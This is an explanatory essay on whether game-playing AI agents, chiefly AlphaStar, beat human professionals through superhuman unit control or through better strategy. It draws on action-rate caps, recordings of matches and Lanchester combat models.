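# Superhuman tactical execution and strategic play in AI game agents

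## What kinds of games are these, and what separates execution from strategy?

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Cicero are AI agents that played long competitive games against strong human players between 2018 and 2022 and came out ahead. DeepMind built AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II, OpenAI built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2, and Meta built Cicero for the board game Diplomacy. The results are hardly in dispute, but people disagree about which skill produced them. They disagree most sharply over AlphaStar, which won all ten games it played against two professionals in December 2018. DeepMind credited the wins to better decisions in its announcement the next month, *AlphaStar* (2019), and denied that faster clicking, quicker reactions or a better view of the map explained them. Many who watched the recordings concluded instead that AlphaStar won because it controlled its army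 with a speed and accuracy no human has. Korzekwa (2019) went through the recordings in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and thought the critics were probably right, though he found the question harder to settle than many of them allowed.

### The three games

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game, usually for two players. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. The player spends these on more workers, on buildings that produce an army, and on research that unlocks better units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each of which has its own units and needs its own plans. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour according to Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) in *StarCraft II*, and about ten minutes, with thousands of actions, according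 to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on AlphaStar.

Players can see the enemy only near their own units and buildings. The fog of war hides everything else, so a player has to send a unit to see what the opponent is building. Scouting matters because every army has counters, much as in rock-paper-scissors. A player commits to certain buildings in the opening minutes and may learn only when the armies meet that they were the wrong ones. The game also runs in real time, advancing about 22 times a second at the faster of its two standard speeds, so factories sit idle while a player stops to think.

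Dota 2 sets two teams of five against each other on a square map, with bases in opposite corners. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Throughout the game, streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers march on both bases, and heroes earn gold from them to buy equipment. Games run in real time for about 45 minutes, and each team sees only what is near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) counts about 20,000 steps per game for OpenAI Five, which acted on every fourth frame, compared with 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. These counts are a poor guide to depth because, as OpenAI (2018) acknowledged in an earlier account, almost every move in chess or Go is strategic, while most Dota actions,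 such as telling a hero to walk somewhere, matter little on their own. A few Dota actions do matter individually, such as a well-timed teleport across the map, and some plans take a whole game to play out.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over map spaces called supply centres. A player wins outright by controlling a majority of them, though a game can also end in an agreed draw or at a turn limit. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously, one per unit. They have plenty to bargain over because a unit can support another player's attack (Italy might ask Austria for help moving into Bulgaria), but promises are not binding. Every player can see the whole board, but not the conversations between other players or the orders they are about to give.

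Diplomacy has few units and orders but a lot of negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages a game. Its 40 games took 72 hours of play, a little under two hours each. The post *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts* recounts two face-to-face games that each lasted at least six hours. Negotiation has to end at some point, but nothing on the board moves while a player thinks, so acting quickly gives almost no advantage. This makes Diplomacy a useful contrast to the other two games.

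### Two pairs of words that do not match

Execution is the speed, timing and precision of the individual actions that carry out a plan, such as moving forty units up a narrow ramp without them blocking one another. Strategy is the set of choices that affect much of a game, such as what to build, when to expand to a second base, whom to ally with and when to fight. For example, a player might decide to attack before the opponent's second base has begun to recover the resources spent on it.

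StarCraft players have their own pair of words. Micro is the control of individual units, mostly in combat, and macro is the running of the economy and production. DeepMind describes macro as "big-picture" management and micro as "low-level" control, and from there it is a short step to reading macro as strategy and micro as execution. That reading is wrong on both sides. (Players don't even agree on what macro means. Korzekwa asked people in a survey to rate AlphaStar's, found at least three usages in circulation, and threw the answers out.)

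Macro involves both strategy and execution. How many workers to build before the first soldiers is a strategic question, but carrying out the plan means returning to the base throughout the game to order more workers and troops, often during a battle elsewhere. Two players with the same plan can end up with armies of quite different sizes because one kept up with this work and the other didn't. Korzekwa describes a ten-second burst of extremely fast play in which Serral, a top professional, was mainly producing new troops just after attending to two battles.

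Micro involves many decisions. A player in a fight has to pick which enemy to shoot first, and whether to pull a damaged unit back or let it fire once more. These decisions take judgement, so they are more than execution, but they pay off within seconds, so they aren't strategy as defined above. Part of the dispute over AlphaStar is about how to classify them. DeepMind attributed the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making", a description that treats choosing better targets in a fight as better decision-making. A critic watching the same fight sees dozens of units moving separately and attributes the win to speed. Both can be right, because picking a good target for one unit takes judgement, and doing it for every unit at once takes faster control than people are capable of.

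Strategy also depends on execution, which makes the two hard to separate afterwards. Vinyals and colleagues point out that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Earlier bots that issued tens of thousands of actions a minute made some strategies worthless. An agent with very good control may be choosing well for itself when it picks a plan built on fragile, fast-moving units, but a human who can't control those units would lose by copying it.

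Dota requires a different kind of dexterity from StarCraft because each player controls one hero rather than many units. Berner and colleagues therefore treat reaction time as the key measure in Dota and actions per minute as the key measure in StarCraft.

### Counting actions

Actions per minute (APM) is the game's raw count of the commands a player issues each minute. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) give a range of 30 to 300 APM for people in general, increasing with skill, and report that professionals often spike above 500. The measure is problematic because of what the game counts as a command.

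Suppose a player orders soldiers by holding down a key. Korzekwa notes that, with the right settings, a computer will repeat the key 100 times a second or more, which is 6,000 actions per minute (APM). Half a second at 100 repeats a second produces 50 commands. A second player, in the middle of a fight, makes 20 exact clicks in five seconds, each on a different moving enemy. Averaged over five seconds, the first player has 600 APM and the second has 240, even though only the second did anything difficult.

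Players also inflate their actions per minute (APM) with commands that do nothing, such as clicking the same spot repeatedly or switching back and forth between groups of units. Korzekwa averaged 50 APM in an ordinary match against the game's built-in opponent and 130 in a match where he added such commands. He thought both matches went about equally well, though he stopped adding the commands during combat.

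Effective actions per minute (EPM) excludes commands judged redundant. This removes much of the padding from actions per minute (APM), but EPM still doesn't account for difficulty. Repeating an order twelve times to make twelve soldiers counts as twelve actions, and an easy keystroke counts as much as a precise click. Neither APM nor EPM measures accuracy. AlphaStar specifies a unit or map location directly, so it doesn't have to steer a mouse and can't hit the wrong key.

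The time window also matters, because an average over the whole game hides a five-second burst of rapid actions that follows minutes of slow play. Korzekwa used five-second windows because StarCraft players did, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

Comparing an agent's action rate with a person's also requires a conversion, because their actions are counted in different units. In the 2017 research interface, sending a selected unit across the map is one action, while a human presses a key, perhaps holds another, and clicks. A footnote to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019) explains how to convert the later agent's actions. Each one combines a selection, an ability and a target, and can register as up to three actions on the game's counter. Moving the camera uses an agent action but adds nothing to APM. A hundred agent actions a minute could therefore register as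 300 APM or far less.

### Reacting and seeing

Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the agent's first possible response to it. In the version of AlphaStar that played the public in 2019, network lag and computation accounted for about 110 milliseconds of this delay. The rest was the wait for the agent's next observation. With each action, the agent chose when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later and sometimes several seconds. If every gap were exactly 370 milliseconds, the agent could respond after 110 milliseconds to an enemy that appeared just before an observation, but only after 480 milliseconds to one that appeared just after, a range that a single average hides. Published figures also measure the delay from different starting points. DeepMind timed its first agent from observation to action, while Berner and colleagues time theirs from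 the event in the game. Berner and colleagues give about 250 milliseconds as a typical human reaction time to something seen.

Humans play StarCraft through a screen that shows one part of the map in detail, beside a small overview of the whole map. They have to move this detailed view, which players call the camera, to see or do most things elsewhere. This limit is separate from the fog of war, which hides whatever the player's units can't see. Even areas the units can see don't appear in detail unless the camera is on them.

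The raw interface has no camera. It gives an agent a list of every visible unit on the map, with its position, health and other properties, and lets the agent act on any of them at once. Enemy units in the fog of war stay hidden. AlphaStar used this interface for its ten games in December 2018. Under the camera interface, an agent gets full detail only in the area it has chosen to view and must use an action to look elsewhere, so it faces something like the "economy of attention" that DeepMind ascribes to human players.

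Even with the camera interface, the agent sees the game quite differently from a human looking at a screen. It reads data rather than a picture, and Vinyals and colleagues list things in that data which a person must remember or work out, such as how soon a visible enemy can fire again. It also receives the positions of visible enemy units outside the camera's frame. OpenAI Five had no camera. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it received all its information at once at every step, whereas a human has to click around the map to check. They wanted to study planning rather than vision, and drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed. They doubted that the difference biased the comparison with humans much, but they report no test of this.

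### Training, ratings and ablations

In imitation learning, a network learns from records of human games to predict what a player will do next in a given situation. AlphaStar began with 971,000 such records, and a version trained on them alone ranked above 84% of human players. In self-play, an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself, and training makes the choices that led to wins more likely. After imitation learning, AlphaStar trained with a form of self-play. OpenAI Five learned only through self-play, starting with random moves. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

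An agent trained by self-play can forget what it learned earlier. DeepMind illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, forgetting at each switch what it knew before. The agent may also never meet a line of play that a person would think of, and such a line is an exploit if it works against the agent repeatedly.

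In finite two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods converge on a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not hold once players need allies, as they do in Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a self-play method that reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, even when players could not talk, because it had learned habits that human allies did not expect.

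Elo ratings measure skill, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft, uses a version called MMR. Vinyals and colleagues approximate a player's chance of winning under MMR as Φ(d/568), where d is the player's lead in rating points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 100 points means winning about 57% of games, and a lead of 400 about 76%. Because only the gaps are meaningful, some of DeepMind's internal Elo figures, which are anchored to a bot that never acts, can't be compared with MMRs from the public ladder. OpenAI used a related scale called TrueSkill, on which a gap of about 8.3 corresponds to winning 80% of the time. Giving each player a single rating also assumes that players can be ranked from worst to best, which is impossible if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A player with a very high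 rating may still be open to an exploit that nobody has found yet.

An ablation changes or removes one component of an agent and measures the effect. An ablation that reduces only the number of actions AlphaStar may take, then measures how far its rating falls, is about as close to a controlled experiment as the dispute over the agent gets. However, most of DeepMind's ablations used one map, pitted only Protoss against Protoss, and stopped training at ten billion steps. They therefore measure how much speed mattered to a reduced version of the agent that played the public.

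## How does fast, precise control win battles, and is it enough to win games?

Two players can send identical StarCraft armies into the same battle and suffer very different losses, because a unit fights at full strength until it dies. An army's firepower therefore depends much more on how many units are alive than on how many are hurt. Much of what players call micro exploits this.

The simplest technique is to concentrate fire. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, give the example of one healthy marine, a basic infantry unit, against two marines at half health. The pair wins, although both sides have the same total health and two older scoring formulas rated the fight a draw. The lone marine takes as long to kill one of the pair as the two take to kill it, so the other survives. Ten marines at a tenth of their health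 would also lose only one. It is therefore better to finish off enemy units one at a time than to wound them all. But if five shots will kill a target and twenty units fire at it, fifteen shots may be wasted. Ideally, each target gets just enough fire to kill it and the shooters switch the moment it falls, which takes a great many commands.

Pulling back damaged units uses the same fact in defence. A unit that retreats just before it would die can come back and shoot again, and the enemy has to chase it or switch to a fresh target. But a retreating unit does no damage, so the timing has to be right for each one.

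A ranged unit can also stay out of reach of a melee (hand-to-hand) enemy. It shoots, backs away while its weapon reloads, then shoots again. Players call this kiting, and it can win a fight with almost no losses. In *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, Churchill describes how the bot Skynet used it in 2011 to stop early attacks by zealots, which are melee units. A single dragoon, a ranged unit, could kill several of them. Skynet won 26 of its 30 games that year against Churchill's UAlbertaBot, which relied on those attacks.

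Fighting on several fronts is harder for people because they can look closely at only one part of the map at a time. A program that controls every group at once can raid one base, defend another and retreat from a fight elsewhere without neglecting any of them. AlphaStar later did something similar within a single battle, using separate groups of Stalkers, a mobile ranged unit. But dividing an army is normally a bad idea, as a very simple model of combat shows.

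### Lanchester's square law

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the model in 1916. Let A and B be the number of units left on each side, α the rate at which one of A's units kills B's units, and β the rate at which one of B's units kills A's. If every unit always has an enemy to shoot at, each side loses units in proportion to the other's numbers:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the fight:

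αA² − βB² = constant

Side A wins if αA² is greater than βB² at the start. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit (α or β) multiplied by the square of the number of units (A or B). The number of units is squared because an extra unit both adds firepower and gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

Stanescu and colleagues repeat Lanchester's illustration of why armies shouldn't split up. A force of 1,000 meets an equal enemy that has divided into two groups of 500, and fights them one after the other. It has about 866 soldiers left after the first fight and 707 after the second, so it destroys an army of its own size while losing about 30% of its own soldiers. Attacking on several fronts carries the same risk, unless the opponent is too slow or distracted to meet each group with a full army. An agent that can manage many groups at once has more opportunities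 to benefit from taking that risk.

Suppose two armies of 20 identical units meet, and better control lets one side's units deal 10% more damage and survive 10% longer. Effectiveness is the product of damage and durability, so these units are 21% more effective (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). With β = 1 and α = 1.21, the better-controlled side has a strength of 1.21 × 20² = 484, against 400 for the other. Since 484 is 22², the fight is as uneven as 22 ordinary units against 20. When the weaker side has nothing left, 1.21A² = 484 − 400 = 84, so this fairly modest advantage in control leaves the winner with about eight units (A ≈ 8.3).

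The advantage can also grow from one fight to the next. If the survivors recover and each side adds 20 units, the next battle is 28 against 20, and by the same calculation more than 21 of the 28 survive.

However, the square also limits what control can do. An opponent who built 22 units instead of 20 would cancel the 21% advantage. To match an army twice its size, an army needs units that are four times as effective. If the model is roughly right, a player with excellent micro who falls well behind in production will usually lose.

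### How well does the law fit StarCraft?

The model assumes that each side's soldiers are identical, nobody retreats, and the fight continues until one side is gone. Range, terrain and movement appear only through their effect on α and β. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out that the two forces receive no reinforcements, and that the equations are deterministic while real battles are unpredictable. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) also criticises the standard model for ignoring random fluctuations. It describes the square law as a model of "all-onto-all combat", but in StarCraft, units at the back of a crowd often can't reach an enemy.

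Lanchester had a second law for fights in which each soldier can engage only one enemy at a time, as with swords. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, without the square, and splitting an army costs nothing. Stanescu and colleagues treated the exponent as something to measure. They generated battles in a StarCraft combat simulator, with a fixed script controlling both sides, and found that an exponent of about 1.56 predicted the results best if one value had to serve for every fight. Applied to the example above, the three exponents give:

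| Exponent | Survivors of 20 with a 21% advantage, against 20 | Effectiveness needed to match twice the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear law) | 3.5 | 2 times |
| 1.56 (best fit in simulated battles) | 6.5 | 2.9 times |
| 2 (square law) | 8.3 | 4 times |

The lower exponent makes the victory in the example a little less lopsided, but it makes good control a better substitute for a larger army. With this exponent and unit strengths learned from 500 battles, the model correctly predicted the winner in 93.2% of simulated fights.

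*Combat Models for RTS Games* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2016) tested the square law on fights between people, using 6,066 fights from 600 recordings of professional games of the original StarCraft. In each fight, one army was wiped out. The best square-law model predicted the winner in 94.1% of them. A cruder model predicted 93.6% correctly, even though it assumed that an army's firepower never drops as its units die. That assumption removes the mechanism behind the square, so the results show that the army with better statistics usually wins a fight to the finish, but provide little evidence about the exponent.

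The sample of fights is also unusual. The test left out fights that ended when new units arrived, which were almost nine times as common in the recordings as fights that ended when an army was destroyed. Professionals also tend to leave battles they expect to lose, if they can.

The best model used the units' published statistics and didn't account for how well anyone was playing. This worked because both players were professionals, and neither was likely to control units several times better than the other. We can't infer from its accuracy what happens when one side does. In the extreme case of kiting, if the dragoon never gets hit, the zealots' kill rate is zero, and adding more zealots doesn't help until there are enough to trap it. The law is a reasonable guide when one side has a small advantage in control, but a poor one when the advantage is very large.

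Stanescu and colleagues also used their Lanchester model in UAlbertaBot to decide whether to attack or retreat. The bot played 200 games against each of six opponents. It won 60.8% when it decided by simulating the fight, 63.9% when it used the Lanchester model with default unit strengths, and 69.7% when the model used strengths learned for each opponent. Those gains came from better choices about when to fight, with no change in how fast the bot could act.

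### Fast bots before AlphaStar

Programmers had been building bots with superhuman control for most of a decade before AlphaStar. The best known early one was Overmind, from the University of California, Berkeley. According to Scientific American, Oriol Vinyals, who later co-led the AlphaStar project, was on the team. Overmind relied on mutalisks, fast flying units that human players normally stack so that the enemy can't pick out the weak ones. EIS's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), a report by the university studio that ran the first competition, says the Berkeley team noticed that some mutalisks in a stack don't fire. Rather than stacking them, Overmind kept them moving, which got more shots out of the group and made it harder to hit. Overmind scouted, raided the opponent's economy, picked off undefended units, and won the full-game tournament.

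Overmind's success didn't last. Churchill reports that its team stayed out of the 2011 competition because early attacks by any of the three races beat the bot easily. The first version of UAlbertaBot was also built around mutalisks in 2010. Churchill thought its combat control was good, but it had serious bugs in its opening play and build planning, and it went out in the third round.

Videos of Automaton 2000, a script for StarCraft II, show how powerful precise control can be. In one well-known demonstration, zerglings, which are cheap melee units, attack siege tanks, whose shells damage everything near the target. The script moves the other zerglings away from whichever one a tank is about to hit, so the shell kills one zergling instead of a crowd. No human could do this for a large group. But the script started with an army already on the field, so the videos don't show whether it could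 have built that army against an opponent trying to stop it.

The bots did badly in full games against good players. After the 2010 competition, =DoGo=, who had played in the World Cyber Games in 2001, beat the leading bots. The organisers were still encouraged, and EIS described a minute of one game between two bots in which it was hard to tell whether skilled humans were playing.

On 31 October 2017, going by the report that Tyson (2017) published two days later, the professional Song Byung-gu played four bots at Sejong University in Seoul. He won 4–0. BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* gives his total playing time as 27 minutes, with the shortest game lasting four and a half. One of the bots came from Facebook. Another, from Norway, reached 19,000 actions per minute, while top human players manage up to 600. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" and blamed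 their defeat on overly cautious strategy. (An OpenAI bot had beaten top Dota 2 players that summer, though only one-on-one.)

The original StarCraft advances about 24 times a second, so 19,000 actions per minute is roughly 13 commands per step. Some of those commands may have been repeats that did nothing, as is also true of human players' counts.

A larger study suggests that competing against other bots prepared bots poorly for human opponents. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, arranged 270 games between 45 human players, from novices to experts, and 18 leading bots from the 2011 to 2015 competitions. When the bots played one another, those from 2015 took the top five places, but the people who played them saw little progress over the years. ZZZKBot, one of the successful newcomers of 2015, launched the earliest possible attack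 every game. Churchill records that it won one competition that year and 87.8% of its games in another, because many of its opponents weren't ready for the attack.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, thinks that as early as 1998 bots could probably beat people who had just learned the game, although he bases this on private conversations with bot programmers. In MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*, Churchill said that bots could beat some amateurs but that "we aren't even close" to the experts.

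### What the bots' defeats imply

Vinyals and colleagues report in their AlphaStar paper that no earlier StarCraft bot had beaten a professional or even a high-level casual player, although the most successful bots had superhuman abilities, such as carrying out tens of thousands of actions per minute or seeing the entire map at once. If speed were enough, at least one of those bots should have beaten a professional, so speed alone can't explain how AlphaStar did.

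Speed may still have been important to AlphaStar's wins. The earlier bots had serious weaknesses outside combat, and their defeats show only that speed didn't make up for those weaknesses. Speed could be decisive for an agent without them.

Lanchester's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a bot's control makes each of its units twice as effective as a human's. If its economy is poor, and it arrives at the main battle with 10 units against 20, its strength is 2 × 10² = 200 against 400, and it loses with about 14 of the human's units still alive. If its economy is competent and its control is the same, it arrives with 20 units, its strength is 800 against 400, and it wins with about 14 of its own units left. Control is the only difference between the two sides in the second battle, but someone who had seen only the first might think it was worth very little.

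The example also shows why it is hard to divide the credit for a win between economy and control. A better economy turned the loss into a victory, but a large enough improvement in control would have done the same, and with ordinary control the second battle would have been a draw. Ablating speed is therefore informative only for an agent that can already run an economy and choose sensible plans, and no StarCraft bot before AlphaStar did both well enough.

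## Did AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018 by out-clicking them?

AlphaStar combined very precise control with a competent economy, so it was the first StarCraft agent for which speed could plausibly have decided a match against a professional. In December 2018 it played five games each against Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz of the professional team Team Liquid, who play under the names TLO and MaNa. It beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December and MaNa 5–0 a week later. DeepMind kept both results secret for over a month. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, reported them on 24 January 2019, the day they became public. (MaNa won an eleventh game, shown live that day, against a different version of the agent that had to move a camera.)

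The match against MaNa is the better test. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind put his Protoss at Grandmaster level, the league for the top 200 players in each region. MaNa specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. He also faced stronger agents, because AlphaStar had trained for another week. According to Korzekwa, the agents that beat MaNa had won 94% of their training games against the agents that beat TLO.

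DeepMind said the matches took place "without any game restrictions". The Escapist, a games magazine, disputed this because StarCraft has six pairings of races and AlphaStar could play only one. All ten games used the same map, Catalyst LE. A professional has to prepare for all three races on several maps, whereas AlphaStar had trained only on this pairing and map. The players faced a different agent in each game, chosen from the hundreds that DeepMind had trained against one another, so neither could use what he learned about an agent to beat it in a later game. These conditions made the matches a narrow test of StarCraft skill, but they don't show whether AlphaStar won through speed.

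### DeepMind's case for better decisions

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won by making better decisions, not by clicking faster or reacting more quickly. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to act on an observation, longer than a typical human reaction time. DeepMind also didn't think the wins came from the raw interface, which let AlphaStar play without moving a camera. By DeepMind's count, AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the game about 30 times a minute, much like the two players, and a new agent that had to use a camera reached almost the same internal rating.

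The players' comments in the announcement only partly support this conclusion. TLO said the agent had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. MaNa said he had realised "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes", which concerns the agent's execution at least as much as its strategy.

DeepMind's argument about speed relies on averages, which hide short bursts of faster play. An agent that played a ten-minute game at 260 APM, except for 30 seconds of fighting at 600, would average 277 APM. That is the same as AlphaStar's average, although the agent fought at more than twice its usual speed.

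The human averages were also misleading. On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's count was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and key bindings that remove units from one group and add them to another. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were "sometimes higher than both players", but it did not change its conclusion about better decisions.

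Without TLO's inflated count, AlphaStar looks much faster. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, thought MaNa's figures were more typical of professionals. He noted that AlphaStar had a lower average than MaNa but a longer tail, so its fastest moments were faster than MaNa's.

Even MaNa's action rate isn't directly comparable with AlphaStar's. A human has to use actions to select units and buildings to check on them. AlphaStar received that information automatically, so it could use more of its 277 actions a minute for commands that affected the game.

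The raw interface also helped AlphaStar in ways unrelated to the number of actions. In one game, MaNa built Dark Templars, which are cloaked. An opponent can't target them without a detecting unit, and a human sees at most a faint shimmer. The game data showed that a cloaked unit was there, so AlphaStar didn't have to spot the shimmer. Irpan says AlphaStar started building detectors the instant the Dark Templars came into range, and he didn't think a human could have reacted that quickly.

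### What the caps allowed

AlphaStar did have caps on its speed. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind listed them in a question-and-answer session on Reddit the day after the announcement, and Irpan repeats most of them. Each cap limited the average rate of actions over a certain length of time, and any actions above the cap had no effect.

| Length of time | Highest average rate | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
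| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

No cap applied to periods shorter than five seconds. AlphaStar could therefore take all 50 of the actions it was allowed in five seconds within a single second, a rate of 3,000 APM, if it did nothing for the next four. It could also fight at 600 APM for ten seconds if it then stopped for five. The caps would have slowed it down in a long battle, but restricted it much less in a short one.

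Viewers saw AlphaStar's APM reach 900 and sometimes 1,500, which Irpan describes as far above anything seen from a human. AlphaStar could have reached these rates without breaking its caps, because the caps allowed short bursts and counted the agent's own actions, some of which register more than once on the game's counter. If every action counted three times, an agent at its cap of 600 would show up as 1,800 APM.

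Vinyals said that DeepMind based the caps on human statistics and consulted TLO and Blizzard. Relying on those statistics may have made the caps too loose. Professionals do reach about 600 APM over five seconds, but mostly with easy or pointless keystrokes outside combat. A cap based on that figure lets an agent fight at a speed that people reach mostly when doing something much easier.

### Korzekwa's analysis of the recordings

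Korzekwa tried to get around this problem by comparing how fast AlphaStar and humans acted in battle. He began with the second game against MaNa, in which the overall figures seem to support DeepMind. AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM, compared with 615 for MaNa.

However, MaNa reached his peak speed early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either of them new orders. Korzekwa guessed that he was warming up his fingers or keeping himself busy. AlphaStar reached its peak speed in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base while keeping the units close together, concentrated its fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and disabled others by using an ability that lifted them off the ground. Once most of MaNa's army was dead, it attacked his workers. It also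 kept up production at its own base.

Korzekwa then asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast, and found 51 recordings of tournament games with at least one of them. He left out files that were too old to open and some that repeated a player, map or pairing of races. He stopped when he thought he had enough data, which left 15 games. For each player, he recorded the three fastest five-second periods and watched the game to see whether the player was fighting during them. He also recorded two to four periods that were mainly combat. He compared these with peaks from AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

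| Rate over five seconds | APM | Actions in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' frequent peaks outside combat | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 | 18 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |

A few of the human combat peaks were much higher than 350 APM, but in those cases Korzekwa found it hard to separate fighting from bursts of production commands or repeated clicks. He couldn't say with confidence that any human had exceeded 400–450 APM through combat commands alone. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, and over 500 six times. It approached or exceeded 500 in all five of its wins over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage substantially influenced the match, and that it probably won through speed.

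He listed several weaknesses in his method. He relied on a fairly small number of people to tell him who was fast, and may have missed someone. He decided for himself what counted as combat, although he wasn't an expert on the game. His software sometimes recorded events a few seconds too early or too late, which matters when each period lasts only five seconds. It also left out some kinds of action, including camera movements. He hadn't studied its code closely enough to know what else it might be doing.

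Most of these problems probably don't undermine his finding that AlphaStar fought faster than people do. He deliberately looked for fast players, so his sample probably overstates how quickly professionals usually fight. Mistakes about what counted as combat would also tend to raise the human combat figures, because people's fastest periods came outside combat.

That finding does not by itself show that speed won the games. A recording shows how fast AlphaStar fought, but not whether it would have lost the same battle at 350 APM. Korzekwa also analysed only the games against MaNa. AlphaStar might have won its five games against TLO without any advantage in speed, since TLO was playing his weaker race.

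MaNa thought that control had decided his match. When someone on Reddit asked whether AlphaStar had won through decisions or mechanics, he chose mechanics, because the games had contained few crucial decisions. He also said that AlphaStar had come out ahead in every game when the two sides had similar numbers of units. Lanchester's law would predict this for a player with better control, but better positioning or a better mix of units would have the same effect, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that he was right.

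### Did imitating humans lead to loose caps?

Aleksi Pietikäinen suspected that DeepMind allowed such fast bursts because it wanted to limit AlphaStar to a more human speed but was "simply not able to", according to a summary of his article on the blog Boing Boing.

He argued that AlphaStar picked up people's unnecessary clicks from imitating their games. Under a tight cap on actions, these clicks would leave too few for fighting, so DeepMind had to loosen the cap. But AlphaStar could then spend the extra actions on useful commands during a battle, and it learned strategies that depended on doing so.

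Vinyals's and Silver's answers on Reddit support parts of this. Vinyals said the agents often repeated move commands unnecessarily, and that this might come from imitation. Silver said training continued to encourage human-like behaviour after the imitation stage, which could have kept the habit going. Vinyals also said early agents with very low action rates didn't control individual units in battle.

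That last point shows that low action rates caused problems, but not that unnecessary clicks were the reason. An agent with very few actions might do better to use them on its economy. AlphaStar also seems to have stopped clicking unnecessarily when it mattered most. Korzekwa saw none of it in the fastest periods of combat, and DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts were high even when counting only effective actions.

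Pietikäinen went further and said that DeepMind most likely knew its limits weren't humanly realistic. But the loose caps can be explained without either imitation or bad faith. A professional's APM includes the same unnecessary clicks, so a cap based on human totals would have been too generous even if AlphaStar had never imitated anyone. DeepMind later trained an agent with a cap of 22 actions every five seconds, under constraints that, as Vinyals and colleagues report, a professional player approved. The clicking habit therefore can't have made a lower cap impossible, although it may have made one harder to impose.

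### The mass-Stalker battle

Critics often point to the fourth game against MaNa, in which AlphaStar's army was mostly Stalkers. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. Irpan writes that AlphaStar sometimes seemed to build Stalkers "in pure defiance of common sense".

Stalkers have an ability called Blink, which lets them instantly jump a short distance to escape when damaged. Blink is hard to use well because the player has to pick the right Stalker out of a moving crowd at the right moment and tell it where to go. AlphaStar did this with three groups at once, attacking MaNa's army from different sides and retreating before he could respond. It gradually killed all his Immortals and won the game.

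Dividing an army is usually risky, but it worked here because MaNa couldn't catch any of the groups and AlphaStar could control all three without moving a camera. With that control, building mostly Stalkers against Immortals was a good decision, though it would usually be a bad one for a human. Irpan thought the strategy might work only with superhuman control. If so, crediting the win to a better choice of army is misleading.

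Irpan also thought viewers were angry mainly because of what DeepMind had led them to expect. Its statements about APM were true, but they implied that AlphaStar would play like a very good human. He argued that people wouldn't have been upset if AlphaStar had used thousands of actions a minute throughout and DeepMind had said so.

### Does fast control count as skill?

Some people would deny that winning through control is a lesser achievement. Professionals practise control for years, and nobody thinks a human champion's win is invalid because the champion was faster. Irpan notes that many people value StarCraft as a competitive game because a better player can win a battle they should have lost.

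This is a good reason to call AlphaStar's wins real wins at StarCraft, but it doesn't support DeepMind's claim that they came from better decisions rather than speed. Human limits also create some of the game's hardest choices, because players have to decide which problems to neglect. Irpan quotes the commentator Day[9], who says that even professionals constantly lose track of things because "it's hard to be a commander". AlphaStar had a limited number of actions too, but it could see the whole map while deciding how to use them.

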